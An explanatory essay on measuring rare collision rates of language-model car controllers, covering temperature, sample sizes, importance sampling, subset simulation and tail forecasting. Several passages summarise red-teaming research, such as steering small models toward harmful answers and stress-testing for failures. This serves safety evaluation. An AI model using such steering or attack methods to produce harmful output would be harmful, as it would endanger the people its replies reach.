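Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare dangerous behaviour. In their experiments, some harmful replies appeared only when the researchers sampled many times and varied the prompts. Models that seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording often failed when the wording changed.

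They are right about slips, where the dangerous action is unlikely and greedy decoding never selects it. But "systematically" seems too strong, because a greedy test overstates the risk of running the same model at T = 1 when the dangerous action is the most likely one. For OLMo 3, the share of harmful replies was about the same at both temperatures.

A test at T = 0 measures the wrong thing if the car will run at T = 1. If the car will run at T = 0, unlikely replies are mostly irrelevant, and the bigger danger is that the car will meet situations in real traffic that the test didn't include. Even a slightly different speed changes the prompt, which can change the controller's choice. A controller at T = 0 can therefore have a crash rate between 0% and 100% on real roads even though each situation has a fixed outcome, and the tester has to vary the situations to measure that rate.

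Greedy decoding can cause failures of its own. When Latif and colleagues ran the original version of their small reasoning model at T = 0, it did not finish reasoning in 36% of AILuminate trials and 18% of SORRY-Bench trials. About nine in ten of these unfinished replies repeated the same passage at least three times. At T = 0.6, the model reached an answer 97% of the time on a smaller set drawn from both tests.

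### The case for determinism

Repeatable runs are still very useful. When a simulated car crashes, the engineer wants to replay the crash, change one thing, and see whether that prevents it. Joshi and colleagues list debugging, regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything) and some scientific audits as good uses for them. They also note that determinism makes a failure easy to reproduce once somebody has found it.

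Even without a deterministic model, an engineer can replay a crash if the simulation saves every reply and the engineer feeds the saved replies back in. This works only until a prompt changes, because the model then has to generate a new reply.

Replay also does not require a temperature of 0. The software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If the logits are also repeatable, a run at T = 1 can be as reproducible as a greedy one. CoRun preserves sampling decisions in this way. An engineer can then run thousands of trials with different seeds and replay any that end in a crash. Seeds are much less effective on commercial services. In the study of clinical notes, the services accepted seeds but still returned different text.

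Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from distributional reproducibility, which means that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same from one set of runs to the next. Estimating a collision rate requires only distributional reproducibility. Different trials can crash in each set of runs, as long as about the same share of trials does.

### Which models accept a temperature

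Official documentation supports the forum reports that o3 and OpenAI's other reasoning models don't accept a temperature. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, lists temperature and top-p as unsupported for reasoning models. According to the error message in *GPT-5 models*, the service rejected a temperature of 0.2 because it allowed only the default value of 1. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 0.7 in its main experiments for models from four companies but had to use 1.0 for GPT-5 mini because of the same limit.

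Some later OpenAI models, such as GPT-5.2, accept a temperature if the user turns reasoning off. A user in another forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, says that GPT-5.4 accepts one in a request that doesn't mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 doesn't, because its default reasoning setting is different. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 lists an option to turn reasoning off, so that model may also accept a temperature when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists no such option, which suggests that the model's temperature is fixed. APIYI, which resells access to the model, tells customers to remove the temperature from chat requests.

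Anthropic has also gradually restricted the temperature setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top-p value, but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide. With Claude Opus 4.7, any value other than the default returns an error, according to AI Beat (2026), a technology blog that quotes Anthropic's guide. The company recommends steering the model through the prompt instead.

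OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, instead ignores the temperature for the same model, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A researcher could run a temperature sweep this way, see no change in the results, and conclude that temperature has no effect, when every trial had used the same setting.

Google's newest Gemini models also ignore the temperature setting, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro probably accepts it. The behavioural-consistency study used a temperature of 0.7 with Google's models as late as March 2026. Whoever runs an open-weight model can choose the temperature, the truncation rule and the seed.

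### What follows for o3

If o3 accepted only a temperature of 1, Mohammad and colleagues had to run Gemini at 1.0 as well to give both models the same nominal setting. They could extend their study by testing Gemini at other temperatures, but they could not do the same for o3, so the contrast between zero collisions and 28 would remain a comparison at one temperature.

This matters less to someone who wants to use o3 as it is. Nobody outside OpenAI can run it at another temperature, so its collision rate at the default is the relevant one, at least until OpenAI changes the model or the default. But outsiders cannot tell whether o3 avoided collisions because its best plan was good or because its sampling happened to suit the task.

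Researchers who can't change a model's temperature have no easy workaround. For a choice that depends on one token, they could calculate the odds at any other temperature from the token probabilities at T = 1, but Microsoft lists those probabilities, like the temperature setting, as unavailable for reasoning models.

Another possibility is to ask the model several times and follow the majority. If it chooses to yield 70% of the time, the majority of five replies will favor yielding 84% of the time, which is almost exactly what a temperature of 0.5 would give for a single two-way choice. This takes five times as many calls, doesn't work directly for a list of 20 accelerations, and can imitate only a lower temperature. But it would give some indication of whether o3 would still avoid every collision if its choices were less random.

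## How many runs does it take to measure a collision rate?

It takes about 3,000 trials without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that a controller crashes less than once in 1,000 trials. The merging study's 110 trials per model were plenty to establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro crashed more often than the human drivers, but barely enough to suggest that o3 crashed less often. More trials also can't make up for untested scenarios and prompts, which sometimes matter much more than chance.

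### What a clean record rules out

A trial either ends in a collision or doesn't, so a set of trials resembles a series of tosses of a biased coin. If the collision rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no collisions in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

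Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. If the true rate were above the bound, at least one patient would have the side effect in more than 95% of trials of the same size.

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. When n is 10, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

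In 110 trials, o3 had no collisions, so the upper bound on its collision rate is 2.7%, just below the human rate of 2.83%. A driver with the human rate would complete 110 trials without a collision about 4% of the time, so this is some evidence that o3 crashes less often than the volunteers did.

The evidence is fragile, though. A single collision would have raised the bound to 4.2%. Even with no collisions, a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error in each direction instead of 5% in one, reaches 3.3%. The human rate is also an estimate. If o3 and the volunteers had the same true rate, all 28 collisions in the combined 1,100 trials would occur in the human trials about 5% of the time.

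Collecting more human data would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from o3's much smaller sample. Waymo makes the same point about comparing its driverless taxis with human drivers.

### A bound is not an estimate

The 2.7% is not o3's likely collision rate, and the zero does not prove that o3 is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons against inferring safety from a zero, since some were claiming zero mortality for new operations after a limited series of patients.

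Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to any reliance on upper bounds, because a deliberately cautious number can distort later calculations and decisions. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a statement of which rates were plausible before the experiment) and updates it with the data. They also warn that priors meant to be neutral can produce different estimates. For zero collisions in 110 trials, a prior under which all rates are equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives half that.

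They advise putting real information into the prior, and some exists for o3. Mohammad and colleagues ran seven ablations, each removing one part of the prompt. Assuming 110 trials per ablation, these produced 15 collisions in 770 trials, or 1.9%. At that rate, a batch of 110 trials would have no collisions about 11% of the time. The full prompt may be safer than the shortened ones, but o3's true rate could also be close to 2%, not far below the human rate.

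### How large a difference 110 trials can detect

Gemini's 28 collisions in 110 trials give a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 34%, using the Wilson formula, a standard approximation for proportions. The human rate is far outside this interval. But each model had only ten trials per starting condition, and ten trials without a collision rule out only rates above about 26%. If o3 collided in a tenth of trials from one starting condition, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no collisions in its ten trials there. A 10% collision rate in that one condition would add only 0.9 percentage points to o3's overall rate.

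A temperature sweep has to compare two uncertain rates. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, the number of trials needed at each temperature is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true collision rates at the two temperatures.

| True collision rates | Trials per temperature |
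| --- | --- |
| 25% and 12.5% | about 150 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

Each row shows a halving of the risk, but the number of trials needed rises steeply as collisions become rarer. Testing five temperatures with 1,140 merging trials each would take 5,700 trials, or about 57,000 calls to the model.

With 110 trials per temperature, the sweep would have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a 25% collision rate only if the rate fell to about 11% or rose to about 43%. None of the seven changes to Gemini's prompt moved its collision rate that far. A sweep the size of the original study could therefore easily miss a temperature effect as large as the prompt effects.

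The number of collision-free trials needed to bound a rare risk scales in the same way. About 300 show that a rate is below 1 in 100, about 3,000 that it is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 that it is below 1 in 10,000. A controller has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. For the 1 in 1,000 limit, a controller that crashes once in 2,000 trials has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a collision, while one that crashes once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

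### The test-miles argument

The same arithmetic applies to testing whether automated cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. This follows from the rule of three, because human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance.

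They also asked how many miles it would take if failures did occur.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on humans, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

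(The figures are miles.)

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and called for other methods, including simulation.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct in general but matters little here, because the 275 million figure doesn't rely on the approximation, and the tests that do would involve dozens of deaths, enough for it to be reasonably accurate.

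Fleets have since driven far enough to measure injury crash rates. Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Detecting a difference that large takes much less driving than detecting the 20% improvement in the RAND calculation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

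Deaths alone are still a harder case, since Waymo's total distance is only about the minimum for a record without any.

The RAND method also applies to simulated trials, and its precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of miles. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which would require about 3,400 trials at the human collision rate in the merging task. The 28 human collisions give the human rate only to within about 37%.

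### Why trials are not interchangeable

All these calculations treat trials as independent and equally risky. Simulated trials can differ in scenario, prompt, model version and the random sampling of tokens. Repeating the same trial averages out only the variation from token sampling.

Mohammad and colleagues used the 16 April 2025 version of o3 and the June 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their counts apply to those versions, and more trials on them would not show how an update changed the rate. Another thousand trials with the original prompt would also not have shown how much small deletions from it could change Gemini's collision rate.

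The effect of the scenario is easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a researcher picks S scenarios at random from all those a car might meet, and runs each one R times. The variance of the estimated collision rate is

V_between / S + V_within / (S × R)

where V_between measures how much the true risk differs from one scenario to another, and V_within is the average variance from the random draws inside a scenario. Extra repetitions shrink only the second term. As an illustration, let the average risk be 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between scenarios.

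| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total trials | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 4.0 points |
| 11 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 3.0 points |
| 110 | 1 | 110 | 2.9 points |

In this example, 110 trials spread over 110 scenarios are slightly more informative than 11,000 trials in 11 scenarios, but one run per scenario isn't enough to identify which scenarios are dangerous.

Whether this matters depends on what the rate is meant to describe, the 11 starting conditions or merges in general. Suppose all 28 of Gemini's collisions happened in three of the 11 conditions. A repeat of the study with the same 11 would typically give a rate within one or two percentage points of 25%, so the interval of 18% to 34% would be wider than necessary. But if the 11 stood for merges in general, the evidence would amount to three conditions out of 11 that produced collisions, and the 95% interval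 for the share of such conditions would run from 6% to 61%.

The human data are similarly limited because the 990 trials came from only nine pairs of drivers, and one unusually reckless pair could account for many of the 28 collisions.

If a sweep uses the same scenarios at every temperature, a difference in collision rate between temperatures can't come from the choice of scenarios. The result still applies only to those scenarios.

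### A result that reversed when the examples changed

An experiment with a simulated driving agent shows that even a well-run set of 100 trials can be misleading. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) tested whether a language model drives better when its prompt includes lessons from earlier drives. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at a temperature of 0, chose an action once per second, such as slowing down or holding its speed, while another vehicle merged.

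Each memory system first collected experience from eight practice drives. Jia and Li then froze its memory and ran 100 test drives. They used the same 100 random seeds for every system to fix the traffic, so they could compare results seed by seed.

The model avoided a collision in 51% of drives without a memory, 67% with a memory modelled on DiLu, an earlier driving agent, and 66% with the researchers' own more elaborate memory, which stores events as a graph. Compared with no memory, the graph memory prevented a crash on 24 seeds and caused one on nine, a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons.

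Jia and Li repeated the experiment with nine new warm-up pools. The model now avoided collisions in only 11% to 37% of drives with the DiLu-style memory, and in 8% to 48% with the graph memory. Compared with using no memory, each memory raised the collision-free rate in the first pool but in none of the nine new ones. Averaged over all ten pools, each lowered it by about 20 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the DiLu-style memory's first result was 57% to 75%, and none of the nine later results fell inside it. The interval was valid for 100 drives with one pool, but it couldn't account for differences between pools because the first experiment used only one. Token sampling is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the model ran at a temperature of 0.

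Even five pools weren't enough in one case. Jia and Li also had the model condense each pool into a rulebook of at most eight rules. The collision-free rate was 97% or 98% with each of the first five pools, which suggested that rulebooks didn't depend on the pool. With five new pools, the rates were 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%.

The experiment is limited by its use of gpt-4o-mini, a weak driver by current standards. A stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, avoided collisions in at least 90% of drives with every memory system and without one. The experiment also used only ten pools, so its estimate of the average effect is rough. Still, for any controller whose prompt contains examples, a temperature sweep that uses one set of examples throughout may give a result that holds only for that set, however many trials it has.

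How often the model made decisions also mattered. In a smaller test with 20 drives per setting, the DiLu-style memory raised the collision-free rate by 40 points when the model decided every two seconds and lowered it by 30 points when the model decided three times a second. The models in the merging study were queried once per second, and another interval might change their collision rates too.

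### Why crashes alone are not enough

In Jia and Li's merging task, a script with no language model selected the slow-down action at every step and avoided a collision in 98% of drives, the highest rate in the task. gpt-4o-mini matched that rate when one sentence in its prompt told it to drive defensively and slow down when uncertain, because it then selected the slow-down action 99.9% of the time.

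To separate skill from caution, Jia and Li defined a second measure before running the tests. A drive counts as "safe and swift" if it has no collision, doesn't time out, and averages at least 90% of the speed of the model without a memory.

| Controller | Collision-free | Safe and swift | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 51% | 40% | 24.2 m/s |
| DiLu-style memory, first pool | 67% | 67% | 25.6 m/s |
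| Graph memory, first pool | 66% | 45% | 23.2 m/s |
| Irrelevant text instead of a memory | 80% | 29% | 22.3 m/s |
| Rulebook, high-scoring pools | 97% to 98% | 0% | 21.0 m/s |

With irrelevant text in its prompt, the model collided less often than with either memory, apparently because the longer prompt made it brake earlier. On the combined measure, it did worse with the irrelevant text than with no memory, and the rulebook's score fell from nearly perfect to zero.

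In another test, the car ahead tapped its brakes twice and then braked hard. With the DiLu-style memory, the collision rate in these dangerous drives was 100% for one warm-up pool and 0% for another. But the model didn't complete any of the drives successfully with the second pool either, because the car timed out every time.

Changing the temperature could produce the same kind of false improvement if it made a controller brake more often. This might not show up in the merging task, because a trial ends when the first car passes the end of the track, even if the other car has stopped for good.

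## Can very rare collisions be estimated from fewer runs?

The risk of very rare collisions can be estimated from fewer runs if the tester knows something about how the collisions happen. In *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016) used only 500 samples to estimate a risk of about 1 in 19,000 that two simulated aircraft would pass too close. In 500 ordinary runs, they would most likely have seen no such event. Methods like theirs need fewer runs because they rely on an assumption, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate far too low. Nobody seems to have tried them on collisions between cars driven by language models, so the evidence comes from aircraft and from rare kinds of text.

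### Running hot and correcting for it

A tester who wants the collision rate at T = 1 can run the controller at T = 1.5, where slips are more common, and then count each crash as less than one. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each trial gets a weight, w, which is the probability of its tokens at T = 1 divided by their probability at T = 1.5. The estimated collision rate from n trials is

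(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

where c is 1 for a trial that ends in a collision and 0 for any other. The simulator's physics doesn't affect the weights, because it is the same at both temperatures.

If a single decision has a probability of 0.001 of going wrong at T = 1 and 0.0099 at T = 1.5, each unsafe choice sampled at T = 1.5 gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.0099, or about 0.10. In 10,000 trials at T = 1.5, about 99 go wrong, and their weights add up to about 10, which gives the correct rate of 0.001. The same number of trials at T = 1 would produce only about 10 unsafe choices. Sampling at T = 1.5 therefore makes the variance of the estimate about ten times smaller, so 1,000 trials at that temperature are about as precise as 10,000 at T = 1. If a trial contains 20 such decisions and any of them can cause a crash, sampling at T = 1.5 still reduces the number of trials needed about tenfold.

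Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to measure how often five small open models comply with harmful requests. They sampled from an unsafe version of each model rather than raising the temperature. They made this version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers, then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. The estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

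The comparison left out every request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary samples. No independent evidence therefore supports the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4.

The method needs the probability of every sampled token, so it works with open-weight models but not with o3. The hot run must also be able to produce everything the controller might do at the target temperature. In the three-token example, a hot run that uses top-k with k = 2 never accelerates, so the resulting crashes are missing from the sample and reweighting cannot recover them. The safest choice is to sample without truncation at both temperatures. If the target setting includes truncation, the weights must use the probabilities after truncation.

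### Why long replies ruin the weights

A real reply contains many tokens unrelated to the crash, and raising the temperature changes their probabilities too. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. The weight of a trial is therefore also a product, with one factor for every token that either car's model generated.

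Suppose some of these tokens are choices between two equally harmless wordings, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 1.5 the probabilities are 81% and 19%. Each likely wording multiplies the weight by 1.11, and each unlikely one by 0.53. The weights still average 1, but they vary more as the reply gets longer. The table shows the effect on the earlier example of one dangerous decision.

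| Harmless choices in the trial | Hot trials needed to match 10,000 at T = 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,600 |
| 47 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 139,000 |
| 1,000 | more than 10²⁴ |

The saving in runs disappears after 47 harmless choices. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens before each of ten replies writes 10,000 tokens per trial. Even if only one token in ten is a real choice, each trial contains 1,000 choices, so the last row of the table applies.

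The estimate usually understates the risk of collision. With 100 harmless choices, a typical trial has a weight of about 0.03, and a few trials with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. A small experiment will probably include none of those few, so its estimated collision rate will be much too low. The tester may not notice, because the sample lacks the large weights that would reveal the problem.

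A smaller temperature increase doesn't make the method work. At T = 1.1, a thousand harmless choices still multiply the variance by about 36, while the dangerous choice becomes less than twice as common.

Raising the temperature for only part of the reply works better. Angell and colleagues let the unsafe model write the opening of a reply and the original model write the rest, so every token in the rest has a ratio of exactly 1. A tester could similarly raise the temperature only for the token that decides between merging and yielding. This would probably help little with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they reason first and the choice may already be settled before that token. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason. They explain how to extend the method to conversations by multiplying the ratios of all the turns, but that product grows out of control.

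Dorman and colleagues avoid the long product by favouring certain outcomes instead of certain tokens. They searched for unusually hard-to-read stories from a tiny model that writes children's stories. Their program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version based on its readability score. The token probabilities then cancel, and the weight depends only on the score. For a driving controller, the score could be how close the cars came to each other.

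### Copying the trials that come close

Subset simulation also works with outcomes. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. In Mishra and colleagues' example, two aircraft fly towards each other at 150 knots each, on tracks 1,000 m apart. A conflict occurs if they pass within 152 m of each other. One aircraft has to judge the risk from noisy measurements of the other.

The program first draws 100 possible states for the other aircraft, projects each one forward and records how close the two aircraft would come. It keeps the ten closest passes and generates ten slightly altered versions of each, rejecting any change that would put the aircraft further apart than the current limit. This gives 100 new samples from the worst tenth of cases. The program then repeats the process with the worst tenth of those.

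After four such steps, 52 of the 100 samples were conflicts. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.52, or 0.000052. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have had a 97% chance of containing no conflict.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the two methods for a conflict probability they give as roughly 1 in 100. With 10,000 samples, the typical error was 4% of the estimate for subset simulation and 48% for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling needed about a million samples to reach similar accuracy. But if the probability were 1 in 100, ordinary sampling should have an error of only 10% with 10,000 samples. An error of 48% fits a probability nearer 1 in 2,000, so the hundredfold reduction in samples probably applies to a rarer event than the paper states.

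In that simulation, all the randomness was in the other aircraft's state. A language-model controller at T = 1 adds new randomness with every reply, so it makes more sense to copy trials partway through. In the merging task, a tester could run 1,000 trials for the first three seconds and pick the 100 in which the cars are heading for the smallest gap at the merge point. The tester would then run each of these ten times from there to the merge point, giving 1,000 continuations. If 50 of them crash, the risky tenth of trials crashes 5% of the time and adds 0.5 percentage points to the collision rate.

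This takes about 10,000 calls to the model, the same number as 1,000 complete trials, which would have produced about five of these crashes instead of 50. The 50 crashes give somewhat less information than 50 independent ones would, because they come from only 100 different beginnings. The method only requires a simulation that can save its state and restart from it. The tester doesn't need token probabilities or have to change the temperature, so the method would work even with o3.

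The method is less reliable for the other 900 trials, which look safe at three seconds. A controller that slips may write one wild reply after three good ones, causing a crash with no warning at that point. Suppose this happens in 1 in 1,000 of these trials, and the tester continues 90 of the 900 and counts each one ten times. The estimate is correct on average, but about 91% of the time the tester will catch no such crash and the estimate will leave out this risk. If the tester catches one, it adds a full percentage point to the estimate, although the true contribution is 0.09 points.

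Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested a version of this idea on half-written text. Their program pauses the model at intervals, groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight. The grouping almost entirely determines how much the estimate varies, but they proved that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the texts.

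Researchers looked for toxic endings to a children's story, where the probability of such an ending was about 1.2 in 100,000. Each experiment used 14,336 samples, so ordinary sampling would have found no toxic endings about 84% of the time.

| How the program sorted unfinished stories | Experiments that found nothing | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 91% | 0.18 times |
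| By how toxic the text was so far | 6% | 0.38 times |
| By the model's internal activations, later by toxicity | 3% | 2.16 times |

Sorting by toxicity found toxic endings in nearly every experiment, but it was less efficient than ordinary sampling because its estimates varied so much. A story that turns toxic at the end may look harmless at the start. The best of these three signals only doubled the efficiency, far less than the hundredfold saving for the aircraft.

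A driving simulator may offer a better signal than a half-written story, because the positions and speeds of the cars are available at every moment. The tester still has to pick the right quantity. Distance between the cars would be a poor choice in the merging task, because the converging lanes bring the cars closer in every trial. The gap the cars would have at the merge point if they kept their current speeds seems more promising.

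Copying trials also helps with severity, because a tester could use one set of weighted trials to estimate the frequency of all collisions, of fast collisions and of near misses. After their experiments, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the same samples. For the widest definition, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the correct probability, while two methods that had steered the model towards the original target gave estimates about 60% too low.

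For a controller that runs at T = 0, only the starting situation varies, so the aircraft version of the method fits better. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to prompts under greedy decoding. They used as few as 200 calls to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies. A program generated their prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, so they call the results reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

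Traffic scenarios have natural quantities to vary, such as speed and headway, but subset simulation relies on small changes to a bad case producing another bad case. A language model may respond quite differently to a speed of 9.9 m/s than to 10.0 m/s, and the search could then get stuck around one kind of crash and miss others.

### Why finding a crash is not measuring its frequency

Many tools, such as adaptive stress testing, search for failures without estimating how common they are. Engineers developed adaptive stress testing for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the moves of another vehicle. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a collision and penalized for each unlikely disturbance, so over many runs it learns a fairly likely route to a crash. With a language-model controller, the algorithm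 could also choose the random seed for each reply.

An engineer can learn a lot from such a route, but its probability is not the collision rate. For example, a controller might crash every time but make 100 harmless 90/10 choices in wording its replies. The most likely wording would then have a probability of only about 1 in 38,000, although the collision rate is 100%. Calculating the rate would require adding up the probabilities of every route to a crash, and the search finds only a few.

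The same gap exists in tests of harmful text. *SCARCE* (2026) separates attack programs, which establish whether anyone can make a model misbehave, from estimates of how likely that is among realistic users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can also miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

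### Forecasting the worst scenarios

Jones and colleagues took another approach. They measured how risky each of a few hundred queries is and forecast the riskiest among many thousands. For each query they estimated p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and turned it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds, then for large n

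ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

This is a straight line, and the Gumbel-tail method fits its two constants to the ten highest scores. The line follows from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, assuming the scores have a common type of tail named after the statistician Emil Gumbel.

In driving, a scenario takes the place of a query, and p is the collision rate in that scenario. Suppose a tester finds that one scenario in 100 has a collision rate of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 1%. A line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

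| Share of scenarios | Collision rate at least |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were. The average error over that range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

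Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller test, which was closer to counting crashes, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, though the forecasts extrapolated less far.

Estimating collision rates by counting crashes can also make the forecast too high. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a true collision rate of 1%, and the tester runs each one 100 times. By chance, a few will have about five crashes and seem to have a rate of about 5%. Because the method fits a line to only the ten highest scores, it would fit this noise and forecast scenarios with much higher collision rates that don't exist. Running the top scenarios again, and using only the new results for them, would remove much of the error.

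Those 100,000 merging trials would also take about a million calls to the model. To reduce this number, Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries that are clearly not among the riskiest early, and estimating each p by importance sampling. Angell and colleagues developed their method partly to supply these probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes forecasting as better suited to anticipating when failures will appear at scale than to giving a precise probability for one of them.

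The 11 starting conditions of the merging study are far too few for this method, because its fit would use ten of them. The tester would have to draw new headways and speeds at random from the traffic the car will meet. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. Small changes in wording can matter too. When Angell and colleagues paraphrased a request to Phi-4, the model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

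A forecast also applies only to the temperature used in its trials. If each crash depended on one unlikely token, a new temperature would add ln T to every score, which would shift the line without changing its slope. But when some crashes come from misjudgements, changing the temperature makes some scenarios safer and others more dangerous, so the ten riskiest at T = 1 may not be the ten riskiest at T = 0.5.

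### Estimating crashes from near misses

Surrogate measures use information from trials that end safely. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest time to collision and the rate of hard braking among the safety measures for simulated agents. Both are available for every trial, so a tester doesn't have to wait for a crash.

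Extreme-value theory can turn near misses into an estimated collision rate. The tester records the smallest distance between the cars in each trial, keeps the trials below some limit u, and fits a curve to how far below it they go. The usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, gives

collision rate = (share of trials below u) × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes how quickly near misses thin out towards zero distance, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. When ξ is 0, the second factor becomes exp(−u/σ).

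Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 trials the cars come within 1 m of each other, and that σ is 0.25 m.

| Shape ξ | Estimated collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| −0.25 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.0016% |
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 0.2 | 0.26% |

With 50 near misses, the typical error in ξ is about 0.14, so the second row could barely be distinguished from the fourth, even though their estimated rates differ by a factor of more than 150. At ξ = −0.25, the fitted tail ends where the cars would touch, so the formula gives a collision probability of zero. The fit uses all the near misses, but it still needs many of them.

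Estimating crash rates from near misses also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. Some controllers may often come close to a collision but always brake in time. Others may keep a comfortable distance until a malformed reply leaves the car following an old plan to accelerate, and those crashes would have no near misses before them. A higher temperature could cause more such crashes while barely changing the number of near misses.

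The choice of measure also matters. Time to collision is infinite for two cars driving 1 m apart at the same speed, because the gap isn't closing, even though driving that close is dangerous.

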